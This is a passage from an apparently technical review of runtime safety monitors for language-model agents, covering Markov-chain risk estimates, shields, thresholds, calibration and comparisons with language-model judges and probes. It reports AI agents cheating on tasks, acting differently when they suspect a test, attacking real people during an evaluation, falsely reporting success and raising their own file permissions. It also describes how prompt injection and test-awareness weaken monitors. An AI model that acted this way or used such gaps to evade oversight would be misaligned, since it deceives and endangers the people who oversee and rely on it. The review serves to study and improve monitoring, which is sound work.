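Restarting in step 4 has the same effect as conditioning on the observations. Suppose a path under some policy matches the observations and ends badly with probability 0.05, matches them and ends well with probability 0.15, and contradicts them with probability 0.80. The probability x of reaching the bad end state then satisfies x = 0.05 + 0.80 · x, so x = 0.25. This equals 0.05/0.20, the share of matching paths that end badly.

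The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the trace, but memory use also grows with the length of the trace. Junges and colleagues proved the problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

They built both methods on top of Storm and tested them on simulated traces, with a limit of one second to process each observation. The table shows how many of 50 traces each method completed in three of the eight settings:

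| Setting | States | Filtering, 100 observations | Filtering, 500 | Unrolling, 100 | Unrolling, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing with a more complex sensor | 41,820 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 11 |
| Avoiding a robot with a hidden direction of travel | 377,101 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| Avoiding a robot that is sometimes out of view | 2,161 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 49 |

Filtering handled the largest model easily and failed on the smallest. The difficulty of a problem for filtering depends more on how many states are compatible with the observations than on the total number of states. An agent monitor with a few dozen states and runs of 25 steps would be a small problem for unrolling, and a delay of up to a second would be tolerable for most language-model agents.

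These figures are for unrolling with an exact solver. A faster iterative solver completed all 50 of the long landing traces but only 35 of the long traces with the robot out of view. Junges and colleagues explain that unlikely traces are numerically difficult for such solvers. A safety monitor should therefore use the exact solver where it can, since unlikely traces are often the most important.

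The result also depends on whether the designer models the hidden state as chance or as choice. In the example with the unrelated files, an attacker controls 1% of runs by chance, so the risk starts at 2.9%. If attacker control were an open choice at the start of the run, the worst-case policy would always select it, and the risk would be 90% before the agent acted. Observations could lower that figure only by ruling out an attack completely. Belief tracking therefore gives graded warnings only if the designer specifies how common attacks are.

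Junges and colleagues assume that the model is known. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn it from simulated runs, with a range for each transition probability. The monitor reports the highest risk over all models within these ranges, still in polynomial time. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the reported risk is never lower than an ideal monitor's. In the paper's experiments, the monitor was safer and more accurate than classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

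However, the learning method needs runs in which the hidden variables are visible, as they are in a simulator. A tester can produce such runs for injected instructions by planting the instructions and recording which runs contain them, but nobody has reliable labels for an agent's intentions.

### Instructions that arrive during a run

Instructions hidden in a web page can change an agent's transition probabilities partway through a run, too quickly for model updates to help. Koohestani identifies such attacks as a threat to agents but focuses on unpredictability instead.

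The designer can model the change by adding a hidden variable for whether an attacker controls the run. Each time the agent reads outside content, an attacker takes control with some probability q, and belief tracking estimates whether this has happened. The enlarged model has fixed probabilities again.

Choosing q is difficult because attackers decide how often and how skilfully to attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted in its second update that prompt-injection attacks were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker with fifty attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. An estimate of q from ordinary web pages would be far too low for an agent that someone is targeting.

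Treating an attack as a choice is therefore safer than treating it as a random event. A designer could have the monitor assume average behaviour until the agent reads untrusted content, and the worst case afterwards. The monitor would then block every agent that opens a web page unless the operator also restricted what the agent could do from then on.

### Agents that recognise tests

The traces used to build a monitor often come from tests. If an agent behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test, those traces are a biased sample of its behaviour in deployment.

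Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of the rounds of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering the question doesn't mean that the model concluded it was in a test or changed its behaviour.

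The bias could be large. Suppose an agent leaks 2% of the secrets it reads when it believes it is in a test and 20% otherwise. If it believes this in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, the leak rate is 2.7% in testing and 18.2% in use. With 100,000 test runs, the designer would know the test rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but it would still be far below the rate in use. Reweighting the test runs, as one would for a change in the mix of tasks, requires knowing whether the agent believed it was in a test during each run.

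The bias can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so a monitor trained on evaluation traces would overestimate the risk in real use. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was not.

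Another experiment suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

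Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a designer couldn't use the 43% to correct a risk estimate.

An agent may also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the cybersecurity evaluation it was taking part in. In reconstructions of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so mistaking reality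 for a test can't be the whole explanation.

The most direct remedy is to estimate the probabilities from real use, with the test traces as weak prior evidence. The operator can also compare how often common transitions, such as reading a secret, occur in tests and in real use. A clear difference would show, before any violation occurs, that the test traces are unrepresentative. Similar frequencies would be mildly reassuring at most, since the agent might behave differently only when it has an opportunity to cause harm.

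### Monitoring effects instead of intentions

One reply to these problems is that monitoring doesn't require knowing why an agent acts. An email with a password in it causes the same harm whether the agent was careless, deceived or convinced that it was in a test. AISI (2026) applies this principle to its own tests in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, writing that evaluation environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

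The reply works if the outcome of each action depends only on the current state and the action, as Baheri and Wei assume for tool-using agents. Hidden instructions and beliefs about tests can then change only the agent's choices, and the worst-case calculation already covers every possible choice. (An attacker who could change the tools themselves would break the assumption.)

The bound is useful only if the operator restricts the agent's available actions. Suppose that after reading a secret, the agent can send at most 30 messages, all to colleagues, and that each message has a 0.05% chance of reaching an outsider through a technical fault. The worst-case leak probability is then 1 − 0.9995³⁰, or about 1.5%, whatever the agent intends. Without the limit on messages, it would approach 1 again.

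The 1.5% holds only if the agent can't influence the 0.05%. A fault in the mail server doesn't depend on the agent's aims, but a colleague may forward a message because of what the agent wrote. The agent also writes the email, so the probability that it contains a secret isn't a property of the email tool. The designer has to treat the content as part of the agent's choice and check it before the message is sent.

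The monitor must also be able to recognise the harmful effect and block the action in time. It can do this for a payment to an unapproved account, but it can do neither for a subtle error that the agent puts in a financial report, where the harm occurs weeks later when someone relies on the report.

This reply doesn't justify the risk estimates from ProbGuard or from Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, even though both watch actions and their effects. Their Markov chains average over the agent's past choices, so an agent with different intentions can have a much higher risk than they calculate. A bound that holds whatever the agent intends requires either a worst-case calculation over its choices or a fixed rule that blocks the harmful action.

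## From a risk estimate to an intervention

ProbGuard intervenes when the agent's probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. The operator has to choose the threshold, the number of steps the probability covers, and what the monitor does when it intervenes.

### Choosing a threshold and a horizon

If intervening means ending the run, the threshold follows from two costs. Ending the run costs C, the value of the unfinished task. Letting it continue costs L if a violation occurs, which has probability p. Ending the run is cheaper on average if

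p > C / L

If a leaked password does 20 times as much damage as an abandoned task, the monitor should end the run when the probability of a leak exceeds 5%. The safety threshold, the minimum acceptable probability of no leak, is therefore 0.95.

This is a version of Chow's rule, which is optimal for a single decision, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). A monitor decides at every step, and waiting can be better. The password agent has a 10% leak probability in Clean, so a threshold of 0.95 would end every run at the first step. Waiting until the agent had read a secret would prevent the same leaks and let the other half of the runs finish.

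When a model has few states, many different thresholds also lead to the same interventions. The password agent's probability of staying safe is 0.90 in Clean and 0.80 in Holding. A threshold of 0.80 or lower never triggers an intervention before a leak, one above 0.80 and up to 0.90 triggers it in Holding, and anything higher triggers it at the start.

The threshold means little without a horizon. From Holding, the leak probability is 0.10 within one step, 0.175 within three and 0.20 eventually. At a threshold of 0.85, the monitor intervenes if it looks three steps ahead but not if it looks one step ahead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. A short horizon can miss risks that accumulate. An agent with a constant 1% risk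 of a violation in every five steps always passes a five-step check at a threshold of 0.95, but has an 18% chance of a violation within 100 steps.

### Stopping, re-prompting, asking and blocking

Wang and colleagues tested two responses in ProbGuard. The monitor can stop the run, or it can re-prompt the agent by adding an alert to its instructions. The alert includes the safety rule at risk, a description of the current abstract state, and the dangerous transition with its calculated probability. The agent then reconsiders its plan and may, for example, turn off the stove before leaving the kitchen, but it isn't forced to change the plan.

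A monitor can also leave the decision to a person. In *NEXUS* (2026), the system checks the agent's plan against a set of rules. If the plan breaks exactly one critical rule, a risk score determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks the user to confirm it. On a synthetic benchmark, using the score this way raised the share of correct responses by 27 percentage points. Changing the score's thresholds from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.70 moved the accuracy only from 0.651 to 0.667.

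The best response also depends on how bad a failure would be. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo. *CASEL* (2026) therefore combines the probability of failure with an estimate of its consequences, and chooses among six responses for each tool call.

### Household agents

The household tests used tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for safe planning, with an agent driven by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. A monitor can lower the unsafe rate just by stopping runs at random, so the last column shows how many runs would have been completed if random stopping had reached the same unsafe rate. Wang and colleagues don't report this baseline, which is calculated from their averages.

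| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Completed with random halting (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 42.6% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 31.2% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 7.6% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 3.8% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 20.6% |

With a threshold of 0.5, ProbGuard reduced the unsafe rate to 52.5% of its original value. Random halting would have reduced the completion rate by the same factor, from 59.38% to 31.2%. ProbGuard did better than random halting at every threshold.

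The advantage is still modest. At a threshold of 0.5, stopping runs lowered the share of unsafe runs by 19.3 percentage points and the share of completed runs by 18.2 points. If the stopped runs would otherwise have ended as they did without a monitor, 51% of them would have been unsafe, compared with 41% of all runs. A curve through the results for the four thresholds has an AUROC of about 0.63. This is close to the 0.641 average that Cho and colleagues measured for ProbGuard's method without written predicates, although they used other tasks and predicted failure instead of unsafe behaviour.

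Re-prompting worked much better than stopping. It left fewer unsafe runs and more completed runs than stopping at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, re-prompting avoided 2.3 unsafe runs for every completed run lost, while stopping avoided 0.8.

It isn't clear how much of this success depends on the probability calculation. At a threshold of 0.9, the stopping version ended about 87% of runs, so the re-prompting version presumably sent an alert in most runs, including most of those that would have been safe. The alert contains the safety rule, and repeating the rule in every prompt might have worked about as well. Testing this would require comparing the method with alerts at random steps or with a fixed reminder, and Wang and colleagues report neither comparison.

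### Simulated driving

The second set of tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. The results show that the method can predict violations in another kind of system, but they provide little evidence about language-model agents because Apollo contains no language model. Wang and colleagues measured how long before a violation the monitor first gave a warning, but they did not test whether the car could then avoid it.

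The table gives the average warning time in seconds. The last column is for REDriver at the strictest of its three settings. REDriver is an earlier monitor that measures how close the car's speed, distance and other signals are to breaking a rule.

| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
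| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Avoid a collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Avoid a collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Safe scenarios flagged | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

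ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios at every threshold. But the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe scenario. Early warnings are not useful if the monitor flags safe scenarios too, so only the results at the 0.3 threshold are informative. At that threshold, the warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios they came less than a second ahead. In scenario 4, the average was 0.01 seconds, a tenth of one control cycle, which is too short for the car to do anything.

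At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, at the same time in two, and later in three. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate, we can't tell from these figures which monitor is better.

The lack of false alarms at 0.3 is also weak evidence, because there were only six kinds of safe scenario. Even if Wang and colleagues checked all four rules in each of them, and the 24 checks were independent, zero alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%.

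In scenarios 1, 2 and 7, the warning time is the same at all three thresholds. The probability of staying safe must therefore have fallen from at least 0.7 to below 0.3 in a single step, which can happen when a chain has few states.

### Calibration

A risk estimate is calibrated if violations are as frequent as it predicts, so that 20% of the runs with an estimated risk of 20% end in a violation. The cost rule for choosing a threshold depends on calibration. If the monitor estimates a 5% risk when the true risk is 1%, it can end runs that it should let continue.

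Wang and colleagues describe ProbGuard's driving estimates as well calibrated, but they report no test that compares predicted with observed frequencies. The household results allow a rough test. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor stops only runs with a calculated violation risk above 70%. If the estimates were accurate, more than 70% of the stopped runs would have been heading for a violation. By the same calculation as before, only about 52% were, so the estimates seem too high for the riskiest states. In the driving tests, the monitor calculated a risk above 50% in three quarters of the safe scenarios. One likely reason is that the violation scenarios came from a tool for generating traffic violations. A chain learned from such scenarios will overestimate the risk of ordinary driving.

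An operator can correct the estimates with recorded runs that the designer didn't use to build the model. *CASEL* uses isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the failure rate observed at similar scores, without letting the rate fall as the score rises. The recorded runs must include enough failures to measure a rate.

The alternative is to set the threshold from safe runs alone, as in *DreamGuard* (2026). The designer records the highest risk score in each safe run, then picks a threshold that only a chosen share of these maxima exceed. With 99 safe runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the standard rule sets the threshold at the 95th smallest maximum. *DreamGuard* repeats this with a lower permitted rate and a separate score for immediate hazards, which gives it one threshold for holding an action and another for blocking it.

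Using the maximum over the run matters because the monitor can raise a false alarm at every step. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of safe 20-step runs will have at least one. The method controls false alarms even if the scores aren't calibrated, but it doesn't estimate how many violations the monitor will miss.

### False alarms when violations are rare

Violations are common in the published tests. More than half of Dhodapkar and Pishori's test runs contained one, so 36 of their monitor's 40 alarms were correct.

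Suppose the same monitor, with its 94.7% detection rate and 11.8% false positive rate, watches 10,000 runs of an agent that commits a violation in one run out of a thousand:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a violation | 10 | 9.5 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 1,179 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,188 |

Only 0.8% of the alarms are now correct, although the monitor is as accurate as before. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would work for about 40 hours to find nine or ten violations, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Having the monitor end the flagged runs instead would be worthwhile only if a violation were about 125 times as harmful as an abandoned task, which may be true of a leaked customer database but not of a misfiled document.

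The monitor would have to flag fewer than one safe run in a thousand for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that it does takes about 3,000 safe runs without a false alarm.

### When a correct prediction doesn't help

Re-prompting a safe agent disrupts it less than stopping it, but can still make it fail a task it would have completed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a small language model that predicted whether an agent would fail its task. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. Although the predictions had an AUROC of 0.94, the interventions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on a set of difficult questions from 64% to about 38%.

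Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The intervention increases the success rate only if p · r > (1 − p) · d, or

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, interventions rescued about 12% of the tasks the agent would have failed (r) and broke about 56% of those it would have completed (d). Interventions would therefore help only if the agent failed more than 82% of its tasks without them. It failed 89%, and in the full test one version of the intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

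Better thresholds didn't solve the problem. Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of the questions without intervention and 54% at the best of six thresholds. At the standard threshold it succeeded on 51%, barely more than the 49% with equally frequent random interventions. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on the way to a correct answer.

These experiments count failed tasks, and an operator may accept many failed tasks to prevent one serious leak. But the experiments do show that a monitor should estimate what an intervention would achieve as well as how risky the run is. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) trained a controller to predict the benefit of handing over to a stronger model. On 300 new tasks, this controller handed over 35% of the time, and 45% of the tasks succeeded. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over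 48% of the time, but only 37% of the tasks succeeded.

### Blocking single actions

Shielding, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids ending the run by blocking only the dangerous action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed a version for systems in which some risk is unavoidable. The shield uses a Markov decision process. For each available action, the model checker computes v(a), the lowest violation probability that is still achievable after action a. If v* is the lowest of these values, the shield allows the action when

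δ · v(a) ≤ v*

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything. At δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 1% if the agent closes the task, 1.5% if it messages a colleague and 5% if it sends an external email. The shield then blocks only the external email.

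ProbGuard calculates the risk for an agent that goes on behaving as it did in the recorded runs, so merely holding a password can trigger an intervention. The shield instead calculates the risk if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on, because the shield can enforce that behaviour later if necessary. The agent can therefore keep working with the password until it tries to do something dangerous.

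Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one because in some states every action is risky, and a fixed limit would block them all. But if some action carries no risk, v* is zero, and any positive δ blocks every action with even the slightest risk. Könighofer and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on the risk within a given horizon and, when no action meets it, fall back on, for example, the safest action.

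Jansen and colleagues tested their shield, which looked ten steps ahead, on a program learning to play Pac-Man. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the program won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, the figures were 7% and 1%. With four, it never won, because ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding it.

Shields of this kind don't limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses four times in a row between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield's limit is a 10% risk of disaster within four steps. It allows the risky action each time, because the agent could still choose the safe action afterwards. An agent that always takes the risky action has a 34% chance of disaster over the four steps.

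*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a harmless button and a disastrous one, and the permitted risk is 50%. An agent that would press the disastrous button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would press it in both exceeds it. The shield sees only the room the agent is in, so it can't tell the two agents apart. It must either block some acceptable agents or let some unacceptable ones through.

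For language-model agents, the clearest results come from Baheri and Wei, who put a shield between seven language models and a set of file tools. When the shield blocks a call, the model has to choose again. Without the shield, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the models. With it, no model was unsafe in any of its 150 runs, which puts each model's unsafe rate below 2% at 95% confidence.

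The shield's effect on task success varied by model. A model with seven billion parameters was unsafe only when attacked, and the shield blocked 39 injected delete commands while its success rate stayed at 55.3%. A smaller model tended to raise its own file permissions before requesting confirmation. When the shield blocked this, the model requested confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. The smallest model always began with a forbidden command and never completed a task under the strictest setting.

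The shield can also act while the agent is still writing a tool call. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a version that sets the probability of unsafe tool names and arguments to zero as the language model generates the call. This requires the operator to control the model's word-by-word output, which companies that sell access to a model often don't allow.

### The feedback problem

Interventions change the behaviour that the model is supposed to describe. ProbGuard's chain comes from runs without a monitor. This is the right model if the only intervention is to stop the run, because the monitor must estimate what would happen without intervention, and it has not affected the agent before that point.

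Re-prompting changes the agent's behavior, so the chain is wrong after the first alert. Suppose an alert makes the password agent more careful, so that its leak rate in Holding falls from 0.1 to 0.02 per step and its finish rate rises from 0.4 to 0.48. The eventual leak probability is now 4%, but because the agent is still in Holding, the monitor still calculates 20% and sends another alert at the next step. Repeated interventions can do harm. Vasudev and colleagues observed agents that abandoned a correct answer after one early intervention, changed strategy, and triggered further interventions until they reached the limit.

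Learning a new chain from the monitored runs can cause the monitor to stop sending alerts that the agent still needs. With a threshold of 0.85, the monitor sends alerts in Holding, and the leak probability in the new traces is 4%. The updated chain therefore gives a 0.96 probability of staying safe, which is above the threshold, so the alerts stop. The agent goes back to leaking 20% of the secrets it reads, and the alerts return after the next update.

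The designer can prevent this by recording in the state whether the agent has received an alert and making the alert an action in a Markov decision process. The model checker can then compare the risk with and without an alert. This requires traces from both cases, so the operator has to keep withholding some alerts, preferably in a sandbox.

A shield is less exposed to the problem because its model describes what each action does, not how often the agent chooses it. If a blocked agent tries another tool, the calculation still holds as long as the model includes that tool. But the shield has to stay fixed during a run. Heck and colleagues show that updating it after every step can allow unsafe behaviour even if each version of the shield is safe. In the example with the two rooms, a shield that may permit one disastrous button could, if updated during the run, permit the one in whichever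 room the agent enters, so every run would end in disaster.

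## Comparison with monitors built on language models

The monitors described so far sort an agent's situation into one of a few states and look up a probability. AISI describes a different approach as typical, in which one frontier agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and the text it writes while planning them. An LLM-based monitor can read an email before the agent sends it, which a Markov chain over tool names can't do. But the LLM's verdict doesn't follow from a model with stated assumptions, so nobody can calculate how wrong it might be.

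### Judges, guard models and probes

The simplest LLM-based monitor is a judge, a general-purpose language model that is given the agent's task and the action it is about to take, and is asked whether the action is unsafe. The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can block the action. The monitor may review the agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

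A judge can find problems only in the part of the run it sees. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares outcome judges, which get only the agent's final reply, with judges that check every step. Suppose the password agent emails a secret to an outsider and then reports that it has finished the task. If that reply is the same as the one it gives after a clean run, an outcome judge can't detect the leak, however good its instructions are.

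Judging the whole trace after the run is useful for an audit but comes too late to prevent harm. To block an action, the language model has to read the trace so far before every step. Over a 25-step run, that means reading 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 steps instead of 25, unless the system can reuse its work from earlier readings.

Guard models are language models trained for monitoring. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes TS-Guard, a guard model trained with reinforcement learning to assess each tool call before the agent carries it out. It considers the history of the run, whether the request is harmful, and whether the action seems connected to an attack. A companion system, TS-Flow, passes TS-Guard's feedback to the agent, which can then change its plan. This reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, and agents under prompt-injection attack completed about 10% more of their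 legitimate tasks.

Another kind of monitor uses a language model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that encode text, instead of a written verdict. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as risk, from these numbers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that a guard model's written output failed to separate pairs of runs with safe and unsafe tool use, although the risk could be read from its internal representations, most clearly in the middle layers. The paper's own guard, TACIT, therefore passes the trace through a language model once and reads the risk from these representations, without generating text. TRACES, a system by Jiaqian Li and colleagues cited in *REVEAL* (2026), also makes predictions from internal representations and models how a run's state develops over several turns.

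TACIT uses a separate model to read the trace, so it works with any agent. Other probes read the agent's own internal activations, which normally only the company running the model can do. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a high score.

OpenAI combines several of these methods to monitor its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. None of these layers is a Markov model. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

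### The SafetyDrift comparison

Direct comparisons between Markov monitors and language-model judges are rare. The clearest comes from Dhodapkar and Pishori, who tested their monitor on 72 held-out runs, 38 with a violation by their labels and 34 without. They compared it with a keyword monitor and two versions of a judge that used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. One version of the judge assessed each action without access to earlier ones, and the other also received the three most recent actions. The keyword monitor flagged any use of a network tool and any code execution involving sensitive data.

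| Monitor | Violations detected (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) | under 0.01 ms |
| Judge, one step | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) | 588 ms |
| Judge, three steps of context | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) | 646 ms |
| Markov monitor | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) | under 0.01 ms |
| Task type alone (inferred) | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) | – |

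The Markov monitor appears far better. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 83%, above the better judge's upper bound of 72%. It also warned an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, 1.8 times as early as the comparison monitor. Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that the judges do badly because they lack a model of how likely a run is to end in a violation.

The last row undermines this explanation. The rule that flags every communication and data-handling run and no technical run should score exactly the same. This is an inference from the proportions in the full data, because Dhodapkar and Pishori don't report the test runs by task type.

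The monitor's own probabilities support the same conclusion. In data handling, the chance of a violation within five steps is 56% to 67% from every state. In communication, it is 85% at the mild level and 97% at the elevated level. In technical work, it is below 5% from every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori get the best trade-off at thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. If they use one threshold in this range for all task types, the monitor will flag every data-handling run, every communication run that reaches the mild level, and no technical runs, so a table with one entry per task type would give the same verdicts.

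The monitor also had the advantage of learning its probabilities from 285 other runs of the same 40 tasks, because Dhodapkar and Pishori split the runs rather than the tasks between training and test. The judges had no such examples. A fairer test would hold out whole tasks, or tell the judges how often each type of task had ended in a violation.

### Labels and late alarms

The labels also give the Markov monitor an advantage, because they come from the same classification as its states. If a judge reads an email, sees that the agent has removed the customers' names, and correctly lets it through, that counts as a miss when the fixed rules classify the run as a leak. Claude Haiku labelled the steps that the rules didn't cover, which may have helped the judges a little.

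An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10 of the 18 violations that the one-step judge missed were really harmless emails, and the Markov monitor flagged all 10. With corrected labels, the figures would be:

| Monitor | Violations detected (of 28) | Safe runs flagged (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, one step | 20 (71%) | 13 (30%) |
| Markov monitor | 26 (93%) | 14 (32%) |

The monitor would still detect more violations, but its advantage on false alarms would be gone. Nobody knows the true number of mislabelled runs.

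The scoring also seems to penalise monitors that raise an alarm only at the last moment. Under the labelling rules, a run counts as a violation only if the agent has used the network, so a monitor that flags every network tool should catch practically all 38. It caught 17, and Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that it often flags too late. An alarm therefore appears to count only if it comes before the step that completes the violation. But the judge is prompted to say whether the current action is a violation, so it would naturally answer yes when the agent proposes to send the email. That is early enough to block the email if the system holds each action until the judge has finished.

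Even allowing for these handicaps, the judges did surprisingly badly. The one-step judge flagged 53% of the violating runs and 38% of the safe ones, and random flagging would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Part of the problem is that false alarms add up over a run. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 5.6% per step would be enough to flag 38% of safe runs at the average length of 8.3 steps. The judges gave verdicts without scores, so there was no threshold to raise, whereas Dhodapkar and Pishori tried the Markov monitor at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

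No judge in the test was given the whole run. Adding three steps of context raised both detection and false alarms. Dhodapkar and Pishori take this as a sign that giving a judge more of the run leads it to raise more alarms without making it better at telling runs with violations from runs without them. The added context led to only two more detected violations and three more false alarms, too few to support a general conclusion about context.

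### Other tests from 2026

A different experiment, reported in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026), suggests that context can help a great deal. It studied runs in which the agent uses only legitimate tools but gradually leaves the task the user authorised. The experiment first tested nine measures of single steps, using three language models, and the best combination had an AUROC of 0.73. When language models instead scored whole runs on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the user's goal and had evidence for its claims, the AUROC rose to between 0.97 and 0.99, even with models of four and eight billion parameters.

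He and colleagues turned this into a monitor called RGE, which calls a language model about once per step and updates its scores with fixed formulas. With the two largest models they tried, RGE detected drift away from the task with an F1 score above 93% on every benchmark. (The F1 score combines the share of bad runs detected with the share of alarms that are correct.) They report that RGE outperformed adapted versions of rule-based monitors, judges and shields. However, they built the failures to fit the same three questions that RGE uses. As in the SafetyDrift test, the monitor's design and the definition of a failure come from one source, so its score on other kinds of failure could be much lower.

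*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) is more favourable to cheap statistical monitors. It examines false successes, where a customer-service agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't. It compares a classifier that uses word frequencies and decision trees with language-model judges, the strongest of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each method ranked the runs by suspicion and flagged the top 10%. The classifier found 72% of the false successes and the strongest judge found 13%, compared with the 10% expected from flagging runs at random.

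Half of the classifier's alarms were still false. Its figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes, so at most about 9% of the judge's alarms were correct. The classifier presumably learned from labelled runs on similar tasks, as the SafetyDrift monitor did. The result shows that a little training data can help more than a stronger model, but since the classifier contains no Markov chain, it doesn't show that a Markov chain is the best use of that data.

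Rules that fit one set of failures can also raise false alarms on ordinary variation. In *trajectory-judge*, a rule requiring a certain sequence of tools caught all 50 runs with a planted wrong-tool fault and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the benchmark's checker passed, because there was more than one acceptable way to do the task. A Markov monitor with a short list of permitted transitions could have the same problem.

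AgentDojo's recorded runs are better material for a direct comparison. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* counts about 36,700 of them, with labels for whether each attack succeeded that don't depend on any monitor's states. Researchers could learn a Markov chain on some of the tasks, give a strong language model judge the full trace so far, and compare the two monitors on the remaining tasks at the same false positive rate. Since the recordings are fixed, this would test detection but not how an agent responds to an alarm.

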